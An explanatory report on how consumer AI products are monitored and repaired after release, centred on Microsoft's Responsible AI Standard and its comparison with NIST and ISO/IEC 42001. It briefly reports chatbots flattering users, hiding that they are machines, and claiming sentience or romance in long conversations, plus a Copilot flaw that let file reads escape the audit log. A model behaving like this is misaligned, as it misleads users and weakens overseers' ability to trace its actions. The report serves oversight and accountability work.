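# Monitoring and Repairing Consumer AI Products After Release: What Company Standards and Laws Require

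## What must happen after an AI product is released

Consumer AI products are AI goods and services that the public uses directly, such as chatbots, image generators, talking toys and automated cars. Their makers test them before release, and the large AI developers publish some of the results. Many faults still become known only once the public has the product, so companies' internal rules, industry standards and a growing number of laws also cover the time after launch.

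These rules cover three things. *Post-deployment monitoring* means collecting and reviewing evidence of how a product behaves once the public is using it. *Safety guidance* is what a company tells users and customers about intended uses, limits and conditions for safe use. *Remediation* is everything a company does to end a failure and repair its effects: fixing the product, switching it off, withdrawing it, notifying people and compensating them.

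More than one company may be responsible for monitoring and repairing an AI product. A *provider* develops an AI system and puts it on the market, while a *deployer* uses that system or offers it to others. OpenAI is both for its chatbot ChatGPT, but a shop that builds a help desk on OpenAI's model is only a deployer and sees much less of how the model works.

### Why testing before release is not enough

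The most obvious difficulty is that users do things no tester planned for. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes how people had come to use ChatGPT for life advice, coaching and emotional support as well as for search, coding and writing. Test questions tend to cover a narrower range. Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared two widely used sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how well the tests match the behaviour of people who attack a chatbot on purpose.

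A model can also score well on benchmarks and still have a fault. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, cites a study of language models researchers had adjusted to sound warm or empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

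Many tests also consist of one question and one answer, which can miss problems that appear in longer conversations. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) scored chatbots against a code of conduct that prohibits, for instance, flattering users or failing to tell them that they are talking to a machine. The researchers tested 15 models on both single opening messages and short conversations of two to five turns, and every model broke at least one rule in a larger share of the conversations. Grok-4.7, which did best, broke at least one rule in 39% of conversations and in response to 32% of single messages. Part of the gap arises because a conversation gives a model more replies in which to break a rule, but the user receives all of those replies. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) similarly reports that, with simulated child users, the quality of answers often fell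 over several turns even when the first answer had scored well.

Real conversations can run to hundreds of turns. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Claims by the chatbot to be sentient, and declarations of romantic interest, were much more common in longer conversations. The sample was small and mostly volunteers, and it is unclear whether such messages prolong conversations or long conversations produce them. OpenAI similarly says that ChatGPT might correctly name a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

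The product also changes after the test. A chatbot consists of a model, a *system prompt* (standing instructions that the company gives the model before the user's first message), filters, and often connected tools such as web search, and the company can change any of these without the user noticing. An update can introduce a fault that the previous version lacked, as with the excessively flattering ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. An update can also improve a product on average and still make it worse in one respect. Huang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 broke slightly fewer of their rules overall than its predecessor, but its rate of failing to disclose that it was an AI rose by 16.3 percentage points. Only retesting every requirement at every release would catch this. Deployers have a further problem, because the provider may change the model their product runs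 on.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Even a realistic test of an unchanging product would miss rare faults, simply because of its size. Suppose that a fault occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations. If *n* test conversations are independent of one another, the chance that all of them come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once must bring that figure down to 0.05, which gives

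*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. For a fault in 1 of 100 conversations, 299 tests are enough. A fault in 1 of 1,000 takes 2,995 and a fault in 1 of 10,000 takes 29,956. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts.

A product handles far more conversations in public use than in testing. A fault that occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations would appear about a hundred times a day in a product with a million daily conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) refers to hundreds of millions of safe interactions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compares test sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with the billions that deployed models answer daily.

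The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate how high the failure rate could be when a test finds no failures. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. If *n* trials show no failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Zero failures in 520 prompts therefore supports only the claim that the rate is below roughly 1 in 174. A model that fails on 1 in 10,000 prompts would pass such a test 95 times out of 100.

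The real requirement is larger than 3/*p* for several reasons. Test writers often produce many variants of one template, and similar prompts yield less information than independent ones. In one of Kaur's worked examples, with 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation between their results, a suite yields only as much information as a set of independent prompts 29% of its size, so testers would need about 100,000 prompts to get the equivalent of 30,000 independent trials. The formula also assumes that the grader recognises every failure. A grader who catches only half of them doubles the number of conversations needed. If a fault appears only late in a long conversation, each trial has to be a full conversation of that length.

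Testing is still worthwhile, as Kaur argues. A clean result on a few hundred prompts is strong evidence against faults as common as 1 in 100. Skilled testers looking for a particular fault can also learn far more from each attempt than from a prompt on a fixed list, but someone must first think of the fault to look for.

### Detect, decide, repair, inform

When a fault reaches the public, the company has to detect it, decide how serious it is, repair it, and inform those who need to know. These steps make it possible to compare cases as different as a chatbot and a car. Cases can also be compared by *time to remediation*, the time until the failure has ended for all users, provided it is clear whether that time is measured from when the failure first appeared or from when it was discovered.

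**Detect.** The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. The resulting overview, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), describes six kinds of monitoring: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people and the system interact, security, compliance with rules, and large-scale effects. NIST found no trusted standards for methods or tools, and practitioners were often unsure what to measure. Interaction between people and systems took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the published research, which may mean that researchers have neglected it. This gap matters for consumer products because a chatbot that flatters a user or encourages dependence is running normally by the usual technical measures.

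Companies have four main ways to detect problems, including conversation logs and classifiers, and each has drawbacks. Logs give the most detail, but they contain users' secrets, and the more closely a company reads them, the more it intrudes on privacy. A *classifier* is an automated model that labels messages or images, for example as showing a risk of self-harm. It can check everything, but it misses some dangerous content and flags some harmless content. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are dangerous, and a classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will raise 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. A stricter threshold would leave reviewers fewer false alarms but miss more dangerous conversations. OpenAI has acknowledged that harmful content got through because classifiers underrated its severity. A classifier that reads one chat at a time also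 misses danger signs that are visible only across separate chats.

User reports cost little to collect, and some companies rely on them alone. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 AI product companies with ties to a startup accelerator and found that three (11.1%) relied entirely on user feedback after release. Perhaps more worrying, seven of the 27 had no explicit criteria for evaluating their product. Participants told Rao and colleagues that feedback comes disproportionately from unhappy users. A person whom a chatbot has drawn into a delusion may see nothing to report. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) favours systems for collecting individual reports, but acknowledges that reports can be noisy, that people may try to game them, and that a report is not guaranteed to lead to action.

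Outside researchers have no commercial reason to ignore problems, but they can see very little. Belli (2026), a co-founder of Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, points out in the opinion piece *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that outsiders can study what a social network shows the public, but only the user and the company see a chat. Researchers therefore rely on logs donated by users, as Moore and colleagues did, or on access that the company grants and can withdraw.

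Once a company finds a fault, it must decide how to respond. It usually does so with a severity ranking, which orders faults by how grave the harm is and how many people it reaches, and an escalation rule, which sends the worst cases to someone with the authority to act. OpenAI, for example, said in 2025 that when its systems detect a user planning to harm others, a small team reviews the conversation and may ban the account or, if the threat is imminent, refer the case to the police. This takes trained staff, who cannot read text as fast as a popular product produces it. Finding the cause is also slow, because the fault may lie in the model, the system prompt, a filter or a connected tool. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, identifies isolating the cause and gaps in organisation and skills as the difficulties that practitioners report most often.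 Some participants at a NIST workshop said it was unclear what the plan was once somebody had found an anomaly. A company that stops to investigate may also fall behind competitors that do not.

**Repair.** A company can choose among several measures, and may combine them.

| Measure | What the company does | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt change | Rewrites the system prompt | Quick and cheap, but the model may not follow the new wording every time, and other behaviour may shift |
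| Filter | Blocks requests or answers that a classifier flags, or adjusts its threshold | Stops some harmless uses and lets some harmful ones through |
| Feature switch-off | Disables one function, for everyone or for a group such as minors | Harmless uses of the function end as well |
| Rollback | Replaces the released version with an earlier one | Improvements disappear and the earlier version's own faults return |
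| Retraining | Trains and releases a corrected model | Slow, and the new version needs testing from the start |
| Withdrawal or recall | Takes the whole product off the market | Users lose the product, and copies already in their hands may stay in use |

Quick measures often contain a fault while engineers work on a slower repair. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company did this with a model in internal use. It paused access, built new tests from the failures it had seen, strengthened the safeguards and then restored limited access. The document also states that developers need to be able to pause or roll back a model because no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. This is not possible for every product, since developers cannot recall an open-weight model, whose files anyone may download. The *International AI Safety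 Report 2026* notes more generally that repairs after release disrupt the services that depend on a model and that current measures have limited effect.

**Inform.** Notices to users tell them what went wrong and what to do about it, and notices to authorities let someone outside the company judge whether the repair is adequate. A company that learns of a new danger also has to revise its earlier safety guidance. A warning protects only those who read it and are in a state to follow it, but a company may be tempted to issue one instead of making a repair because it costs less. The participants whom Rao and colleagues quote saw few incentives to report to authorities or other companies. Disclosure can expose a company to lawsuits and reveal trade secrets. Even a willing company may not know where to report a problem with a model's behaviour, as distinct from an ordinary security flaw, and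 the public databases of AI incidents each apply their own criteria.

### Who can enforce a requirement

Requirements to do all this come from four sources, and the practical difference between them is who can compel a company to comply.

An *internal responsible-AI standard*, such as Microsoft's, is a company's own set of binding rules for how its teams build, release and run AI products. It can be very specific because the people who write it know the product. But only the company's management enforces it, and management can also amend it or grant exceptions.

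Outside bodies such as NIST and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publish voluntary standards, which companies can ignore unless a contract or law makes them binding. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that both NIST's guidance on generative AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI call for monitoring after release. Signing the EU code is voluntary, and more than two dozen companies had done so by December 2025, but they sign it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, which is legally binding.

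A statute binds every company within its scope, and public authorities can investigate and penalise breaches. Some statutes also let injured people sue. How much a statute achieves depends on who supplies the evidence. Belli objects that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, both rest mainly on self-assessment, in which the company chooses the test, runs it and publishes the result, with no requirement for a third party to confirm it. The objection has some force, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that limited incident reporting and monitoring make it difficult to tell how consistently companies carry out the practices they describe.

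Court and regulator orders are the narrowest source of duties and the hardest to evade. An order applies to a named company, requires it to do or stop doing something, and carries penalties for disobedience. Orders usually come only after harm has occurred and someone has gathered enough evidence to act on. A newly filed lawsuit, by contrast, contains only allegations, and the company need not change anything unless a court rules or the parties settle.

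## What Microsoft's internal standard requires, and how it compares with NIST and ISO

Microsoft introduced its Responsible AI Standard internally in 2019 and released the second version to the public in June 2022 (Microsoft, 2022). Microsoft has since rewritten the standard, but the second version is still the latest full text available outside the company. That version has 17 goals, derived from six principles such as fairness and accountability. Each goal has numbered requirements that product teams must carry out, and some goals also have recommended tools and practices.

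Three goals on reliability and safety, RS1 to RS3, apply to all of Microsoft's AI systems and contain most of the duties that continue after release. Difficult cases go to the central Office of Responsible AI, which also reviews the most sensitive systems. Microsoft removed internal links, references and examples before publishing the standard, so its own teams may have had more detailed instructions than the public text.

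### RS1: safety guidance

RS1 concerns the conditions under which a system works safely. A team first writes down what reliable and safe behaviour means for its system and what overall error rate is acceptable (RS1.1). It then identifies the *operational factors*, the features of the input, use and surroundings that must be managed for the system to work safely (RS1.3). Examples are background noise for speech recognition and image resolution for face recognition. The team sets an acceptable range for each factor and an acceptable error rate within those ranges (RS1.4). It also identifies any uses that need narrower ranges or fewer errors (RS1.5), and checks that the training and test data cover the intended uses and a suitable spread of settings (RS1.2).

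The team next writes a test plan (RS1.6), carries it out, records the results and decides how often to repeat the tests after release (RS1.7). If the system fails within the ranges set for it, the team must work on the problem. If it still cannot meet the release criteria, RS1.8 requires the team to reconsider the intended uses and update the documentation, but does not itself forbid the release.

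This scheme suits a system with one task better than a chatbot. Microsoft published it five months before ChatGPT appeared. A chatbot's operational factors might include the language, the length of the conversation and the user's state of mind, none of which the company controls very well. Verifying that rare errors stay within an acceptable rate also takes a very large number of test conversations. Microsoft added a separate set of requirements for generative AI in 2023.

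RS1.5 covers both false positives and false negatives. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) gives an example of the trade-off between them from the image generator MAI-Image-1. Testers noticed that a harmless request, such as one for people jumping on a trampoline, could produce unrequested pictures of children. The team made the filter more sensitive, even though it would also block some harmless pictures, because the possible harm to children was more serious.

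Under the last requirement, RS1.9, Microsoft must turn this work into safety guidance. It must give customers and potential customers the results of the data checks and the tests, information about failures the team could not resolve, and a list of unsupported uses. For platform services, on which other organisations build their own products, this information goes into a document called a Transparency Note. RS1.9 prescribes no particular format for consumer products, and what consumers get can look quite different from test results. For example, the help page *Microsoft Copilot for Young People* tells young users of Microsoft's chatbot Copilot that AI is a tool and not a friend, and that they should take sensitive or important questions to a trusted adult first. Copilot also encourages them to check for mistakes. Most teenagers will find such advice easier to follow than a table of error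 rates, but it leaves much of the checking to them.

### RS2: failures and repairs

RS2's stated aim is to minimise the time it takes to fix predictable or known failures. Teams list the failures they can foresee for each intended use, and use the system's impact assessment to record whom each failure would harm (RS2.1). Microsoft (2022) published a template for this assessment.

The team then prepares a response to every foreseeable failure that is likely to harm someone (RS2.2). Where possible, it designs the system to avoid the failure or estimates how long a repair would take. If design cannot prevent the failure, the team builds a fallback option and estimates how long people would need to start and use it. It also prepares instructions and training for those who oversee the system. RS2.4 extends the training to system owners, developers and customer support. Microsoft recommends a failure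 mode and effects analysis, an engineering method in which a team examines how each part of a system could fail and what would follow.

For a product already in public use, RS2.3 matters most, because it deals with failures that nobody foresaw. A team must document:

1. its rollback plan, and how long it may take to return the entire system to an earlier version;
2. how it can switch features off, and how long that may take;
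3. how it updates each model, and how long the update may take to arrive everywhere;
4. how it will tell customers, partners and end users about changes, about what it has learned of the failure and about the best ways to limit the harm.

Each of the three times runs until the measure has taken effect "across all endpoints", which for a consumer product would include every app and device. This is strict, because a repair that reaches most users within an hour may take days to reach phones whose owners seldom update their apps.

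### RS3: monitoring

Under RS3, a team first makes an inventory of its monitoring methods, which must include the system's own data and alerts, a way for customers to report failures, and a way for the general public to give feedback (RS3.1). The public channel matters because people outside the company may notice a problem first, as in an example Microsoft gave when it released the standard. In March 2020, an academic study found that speech-to-text products across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for members of some Black communities as for white users. Microsoft concluded that its pre-release tests had not covered enough varieties of speech.

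Each channel needs a written procedure (RS3.2) that sets out which events the team will monitor, how often it will review them, and how it will reproduce failures, rank problems and schedule their resolution. The procedure must also explain how urgent issues reach the Office of Responsible AI and ensure that customer service knows how to respond.

Several requirements cover changes in a system or its use. When people start to use the system in a new way, the team decides whether to support that use, then either tests the system for it or lists it as unsupported (RS3.3). Some *Sensitive Uses*, which Microsoft defines as those that could seriously affect a person's legal status, opportunities, health or human rights, require a separate evaluation. If the system then misses the release criteria, the Office of Responsible AI decides what to do (RS3.4). Teams repeat the tests that the standard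 marks as ongoing (RS3.5) and must make and carry out a plan when the system no longer meets a target (RS3.6). They must also revise the documentation when there are new uses, new functions or new findings about performance (RS3.8). Unresolved issues go to the Office of Responsible AI (RS3.9).

RS3.7 applies when evidence refutes the claim that a system is fit for an intended use. The team must then close the gap, discontinue the system, or remove the use from its customer materials and tell current customers about the problem. In each case it must also publish revised documentation. The third option is limited, since the function could keep running for people who already rely on it.

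Microsoft withdrew functions from its face-analysis service, Azure Face, when it brought the service into line with the standard in 2022. It announced that it would retire tools intended to infer emotions, gender or age from a face. For emotions, it cited the lack of scientific agreement on what the word means, doubts about whether such inferences hold across regions and groups, and privacy concerns. Microsoft says expert criticism and its own review led to the decision, so this is evidence that the company applied its fitness-for-purpose rules, but it provides little evidence of how well the company's monitoring detects failures.

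### A worked plan for an invented feature

Suppose a company adds a feature called Check-in to a consumer chatbot. The chatbot remembers events a user mentions, such as a job interview, and sends a message the next day to ask how they went. People use Check-in in 300,000 conversations a day. The feature, figures and times in this example are invented. An RS2 and RS3 plan for it might look like this.

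| Requirement | Entry in the plan | Invented time |
|---|---|---|
| RS2.1–2.2, preventable failure | Check-in asks cheerfully about a pregnancy that has ended. The design excludes pregnancy, illness and death from its memory, and users can delete anything that slips through | 10 minutes to delete an item everywhere |
| RS2.1–2.2, failure that design cannot rule out | The classifier misses a sign of suicidal intent. As a fallback, a help button on every screen opens a list of crisis lines | 2 seconds |
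| RS2.2 and RS2.4, training | Support staff and engineers practise both cases | Before launch, then every 6 months |
| RS2.3, switch-off | Engineers disable Check-in on the servers, but phones may still show messages scheduled for the next day | 1 hour for most users, 24 hours for all |
| RS2.3, rollback | The previous version of the whole product replaces the current one on servers and phones | 72 hours |
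| RS2.3, model update | The company retrains, tests and releases the model | 21 days |
| RS2.3, notice | Affected users get a message in the app, with advice on what to do | 2 days after the decision |
| RS3.1–3.2, classifier alerts | Trained reviewers read flagged conversations | Within 4 hours |
| RS3.1–3.2, reports in the app | Support staff sort them by severity | Every day |
| RS3.1–3.2, public web form | Anyone may use it, including parents without an account | Every week |
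| RS3.2 and RS3.9, escalation | Any risk to life goes to the central responsible-AI office | Within 4 hours |
| RS3.5–3.6, repeated tests | The team reruns its tests and acts on missed targets | Monthly, and before each model change |
| RS3.7, refuted use | If evidence shows that Check-in is unsuitable for teenagers, the company ends it for them and tells parents | 5 days |

Now suppose that a fault nobody foresaw appears. When a family shares an account, Check-in sometimes asks a child about a parent's divorce. It happens in 1 of 10,000 conversations, or 30 times a day. The classifier looks for signs of self-harm, so it raises no alarm. A parent fills in the web form on the first day. Counted from the fault's first appearance, the time to remediation is

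*T* = *t*(detect) + *t*(decide) + *t*(repair)

The form may wait seven days for its weekly review. If the team then needs a day to reproduce the fault and decide what to do, and another day to switch the feature off fully, *T* is nine days and the fault affects about 270 conversations. Only two of those days come after the company discovers the fault. Cutting the switch-off from 24 hours to one would keep the fault from affecting about 29 of those conversations, while reading the web form every day would protect up to 180. The RS2.3 times are therefore incomplete without the review schedule in RS3.2.

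Rollback would still leave the muddled memories in the company's database, where they could cause the same fault when Check-in returned. RS2.3 does not mention stored data, so a careful team would have to add a step to the plan to delete them.

Microsoft requires teams to document the times but sets no maximum for any of them in the public text. A team that wrote 90 days instead of 24 hours would still satisfy RS2.3, despite the stated aim of minimising the time. RS2 also does not require a drill to check whether the estimate is realistic. This flexibility has some merit, since one limit for all products would probably be too lax for a chatbot that children use and too strict for software on customers' own machines. Documenting the times is also useful because a team may discover before launch that it has no working rollback. But teams need not publish the times, so users have no promised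 time against which to judge an actual repair.

### The version of 2025–26

Microsoft reorganised the whole standard in 2025–26 and described the result in its transparency report (covered in Lagonsin, *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report*, 2 September 2026). More than 80 employees from over 30 teams contributed to the new version, and the company analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws.

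The new standard has two chapters. The Developer Chapter covers AI technology that Microsoft builds, with separate requirements for models, platform services and applications. The Deployer Chapter covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft gives to its employees or offers to the public through its websites and products. This use of "deployer" is narrower than usual. Copilot, a Microsoft application, would come under the Developer Chapter even if another company supplied its model.

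For the period after release, the Deployer Chapter requires a written incident response plan and suitable monitoring, for example through logs, usage data and user feedback. Teams work with the application's original developer where feasible and pass on what they learn. The web version of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* also lists corrective action among the steps that follow launch. These duties resemble RS2 and RS3, but Microsoft may have to wait for another company to repair the product.

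In the Developer Chapter, *core requirements* apply to everything in a category, while *scenario requirements* apply only in particular cases, such as the most capable models, agents that carry out tasks in several steps, and sensitive interactions. This structure lets Microsoft add rules for a new kind of risk without rewriting the rest.

The scenario requirements most relevant to consumer chatbots are in the new Sensitive Interactions Policy. It covers the social and emotional risks of using systems that combine open-ended conversation with memory and personalisation across sessions. Teams must apply techniques to prevent *anthropomorphic* behaviour, in which a system acts as though it were a person, and must set boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement. Young users get stronger safeguards. The invented Check-in feature would clearly fall under this policy because the chatbot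 remembers an interview and asks about it the next day, much as a friend would.

Microsoft says its measures under the policy include system prompts, classifiers, prepared responses to signs of self-harm, age-based access and parental controls. *Safe Participation Framework* (Jackson and Benn, 2026) describes similar measures in Copilot. Users must sign in, and Microsoft restricts access for children under 13, or under a higher age where local law sets one. Copilot directs people to crisis support when it detects a risk of self-harm, reminds them to take breaks and offers tools for reporting problems. Jackson and Benn, who are Microsoft's heads of digital safety and privacy, do not name the Sensitive Interactions Policy or give figures on how well the measures work.

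Neither the new standard nor the policy appears to be public in full. Microsoft's *Principles and approach* page presents the Responsible AI Standard, but outsiders know the 2026 version only from Microsoft's summaries. They cannot see how the policy defines anthropomorphic behaviour, how much of it is acceptable or how teams must test for it. It is also unclear from the summaries whether teams must still document the times that RS2.3 required. Microsoft mentions monitoring, incident response plans and reliable shutdown mechanisms, but these may or may not include such times. Critics could at least compare a failure with a numbered requirement in the 2022 text.

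### Comparison with NIST and ISO

The two best-known voluntary standards, from NIST and ISO, came out after Microsoft's 2022 text. NIST published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. It describes desirable outcomes under four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), and Microsoft now organises its own programme under the same headings. MANAGE 4 covers response, recovery and communication once a system is in use.

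ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, and Microsoft contributed to its development. The standard covers an organisation's *management system*, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which it runs its AI work. To be certified, an organisation must meet all the numbered clauses. It must also consider the controls in Annex A, but may leave out any control if it can justify doing so.

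| Subject | Microsoft, 2022 | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring in use | RS3.1–3.2: an inventory of channels and a procedure for each | MANAGE 4.1: a working plan for monitoring after deployment | Control A.6.2.6: written arrangements for monitoring, repairs, updates and support |
| Reports from outside | RS3.1: channels for customers and the public | MANAGE 4.1: input from users and others, with means of appeal and override | Control A.8.3: a way for interested parties to report adverse impacts |
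| Unforeseen failures | RS2.3: rollback, switch-off and model update, with a time for each | MANAGE 2.3 and 2.4: procedures for unknown risks and means of deactivation | Control A.6.2.6: repairs and updates in general |
| Notice of failures | RS2.3: customers, partners and end users | MANAGE 4.3: relevant parties, including affected communities | Control A.8.4: a plan for communicating incidents to users |
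| Correction and learning | RS3.5–3.7: repeated tests, plans to close gaps, action on refuted uses | MANAGE 4.2: measurable improvements as part of updates | Clause 10.2: correction, removal of the cause and a check that the action worked |
| Maximum repair time | None | None | None |

Microsoft's standard is the most specific about how to repair a product. Unlike the NIST and ISO documents, it requires a documented time for a rollback or a switch-off. NIST's framework covers more people, because "affected communities" can include those who never used the product, such as a woman whose face appears in a stranger's AI-generated picture. Microsoft's requirement RS2.3 provides for notice to customers, partners and end users, and she may be none of these. NIST's framework also calls for a means of appeal, which Microsoft's three reliability goals do not include. That omission would matter to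 a user whose account the company closed after a classifier wrongly flagged a joke.

ISO/IEC 42001 goes furthest in dealing with causes. When an organisation finds a *nonconformity*, a failure to meet a requirement, clause 10.2 requires it to correct the problem, deal with the consequences and consider whether it must remove the cause to prevent a recurrence. It must then review whether its action worked. ISO calls removing the cause "corrective action", whereas in product law the term covers making a faulty product comply, disabling it, withdrawing it or recalling it. The difference matters because a harmful chatbot answer is not automatically a nonconformity. If the company expected occasional harmful answers and followed its own procedures, the management system may have worked as intended.

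In July 2024, NIST added a generative AI profile that suggests specific actions under the framework's headings. Under MANAGE 4, these include procedures for monitoring after deployment, records of errors and near misses, reviews after incidents, and reports to authorities where the law requires them. Under MANAGE 2.4, the profile suggests setting criteria for deactivating a system and giving stakeholders a timeline for the remediation plan. The timeline goes beyond RS2.3 in that it is meant for people outside the team, but the organisation still chooses its length.

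The Microsoft, NIST and ISO texts are not laws, unlike the EU AI Act, which requires a monitoring plan. However, a company can lose its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate if it fails to comply with that standard.

### What ISO certification checks

Independent certification bodies, not ISO, issue the certificates, which normally last three years, with annual audits in between. Their auditors read policies and risk assessments, interview staff and examine a sample of records. They check whether the management system meets the standard within a stated scope, which may cover only some of a company's products. For the Check-in feature, an auditor might look for a monitoring procedure, evidence that staff follow it and a record of what happened after a complaint.

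The auditor would not normally ask the chatbot thousands of questions or measure how often it gives dangerous answers. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate or repair time. If the company's procedure allowed a week for reading the public web form, and staff read it every week, the auditor could find no fault even while the divorce questions continued. But an audit could reveal that staff had ignored the form for a month. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) links certification to the need to demonstrate consistent practice, and an audit can provide some evidence of that, but much less evidence about whether a particular product is safe.

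Microsoft's examples of certified systems are mostly products for businesses and professionals, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub Copilot and Security Copilot. They also include Copilot Health, which answers consumers' health questions and opened to selected adult users in the United States in May 2026. Microsoft does not list the general consumer version of Copilot, but that version may still be certified, because Microsoft does not present the list as complete.

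## How Microsoft enforces its standard: Bing Chat, Copilot Designer and the review figures

ISO auditors come once a year and look at samples, so Microsoft's own staff enforce the Responsible AI Standard day to day. Microsoft publishes yearly figures on this work, which show fairly well how much it reviews products before release but much less about how quickly it repairs faulty ones. Two older cases, the chatbot Bing Chat and the image generator Copilot Designer, show more about how the company responds to warnings.

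### Who enforces the standard

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI handles the difficult cases. The company also has a Responsible AI Council, led by its president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. The Council consists of corporate vice presidents from all areas of the business, including engineering and sales, and holds quarterly oversight meetings with senior leaders. Below the Council, leaders in each division carry out new policies, and employees called champions help product groups apply the standard day to day. The company's responsible-AI leaders also regularly brief the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee.

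This structure helps with repairs because a vice president who runs an engineering division can order engineers to make them, which a policy office usually cannot do. But these vice presidents also have to release products on time. The board committee faces less of that pressure, though Microsoft describes the committee's role as following progress and discussing risks, and does not mention any power to stop a release.

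Employees who think a product is unsafe can report it through the company's whistleblower process, which Microsoft updated in 2025–26 to cover concerns about AI. Microsoft has not published the number of these reports or what became of them.

Microsoft's most thorough check before release is the Sensitive Use review, which covers systems that could seriously affect someone's rights, health or prospects. Its account of Copilot Health, a consumer service for health questions, shows some of what a review involves. The product team and the Office of Responsible AI identified two main risks: answers not based on credible sources, and answers based on too little information about the user. A person who asks about a sore calf may not mention a recent long-haul flight, which could mean the pain is much more serious. The team therefore designed the service to ask follow-up questions and to favour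 sources that meet published criteria for credibility. More than 250 clinicians, along with members of the public, assessed it before Microsoft released it to a limited group. These precautions are sensible, but Microsoft gives no error rates from the tests, so outsiders cannot tell how well the precautions worked.

### What the review figures show

Microsoft counted more than 450 Sensitive Use reviews from July 2025 to June 2026. The programme has handled just over 1,900 cases since 2019, so almost a quarter of them came in that year. More than 30% of the year's cases concerned AI agents or similar autonomous functions, and nearly 30% concerned systems built for particular customers. In the same period, Microsoft carried out nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features, about ten per working day.

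Specialists could not study that many releases in equal depth. Employees instead answer a few factual questions about their product, and a tool sets the requirements based on the product's level of risk. This leaves specialists more time for the harder cases, but a team that misjudges its own product may get too light a review. Microsoft says it has added quality checks to catch these mistakes. Its AI Red Team, which attacks products to find their weaknesses, carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. That is roughly one for every 25 generative AI reviews, although the two figures cover different twelve-month periods and one operation may cover several features.

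Microsoft describes the same 450 cases as "reviewed" in one place and "submitted" in another, so some may have been withdrawn or still awaiting a decision.

Microsoft does not state how many of the 2,500 releases its reviewers refused, delayed or changed. The published total would be the same if they had approved every release unaltered. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* mentions the company's claim, in an earlier report, that it had declined to build and deploy certain AI applications. But a count of refusals would miss some of the effects of review, because a good review may lead a team to repair its product or drop the idea before anyone refuses it. The number of products that reviewers changed, with a few examples of the changes, would be more useful.

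### Incidents after release

In 2025 Microsoft wrote incident response playbooks on 13 topics that give its security, product and legal teams a common process. Staff practise them in tabletop exercises and drills. This goes further than the 2022 standard, which required plans for a rollback or switch-off but did not require staff to rehearse them.

The Microsoft Security Response Center investigates reported problems. It received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, and more than 600 of them became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft classified the cases as follows.

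| Classification | Share of cases | What it usually means |
|---|---|---|
| Not a vulnerability | 28.0% | The report did not meet Microsoft's criteria for a security flaw |
| Information disclosure | 21.3% | Someone could see data they should not see |
| AI-derived harm | 13.0% | Microsoft gives no definition beside the figure |
| Spoofing | 7.8% | A person or system could pass as another |
| Not a safety harm | 7.4% | The report did not meet the criteria for harmful content or behaviour |
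| Elevation of privilege | 5.6% | Someone could gain powers they should not have |
| Remote code execution | 5.0% | An attacker could run programs on another machine |
| No repro | 4.5% | Staff could not reproduce the problem |
| Five smaller categories | 7.4% | Tampering, denial of service and others |

If the shares refer to the 600-odd full cases, "AI-derived harm" accounts for some 80 or 90 of them. This is not a count of people harmed. The Center deals mainly with security, and many of its reports come from researchers who know how to file them. A parent whose child has become attached to a chatbot is more likely to press a feedback button or complain to customer service, and the figures do not include complaints made in those ways. They also do not separate consumer products from business software. Microsoft warns that the data are noisy and indicate trends rather than precise measurements.

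Microsoft describes a fault that outside researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could use Copilot to read files without leaving the usual entry in the audit log, which shows a company who opened what. Microsoft 365 Copilot is mainly a business product, but the problem of reconstructing what happened is the same for a consumer chatbot. A separate, more detailed logging system had captured the activity, so Microsoft could search more than 90 million security logs for customers who might have been affected. It found no evidence of harm and no confirmed attacks, and it repaired the audit log.

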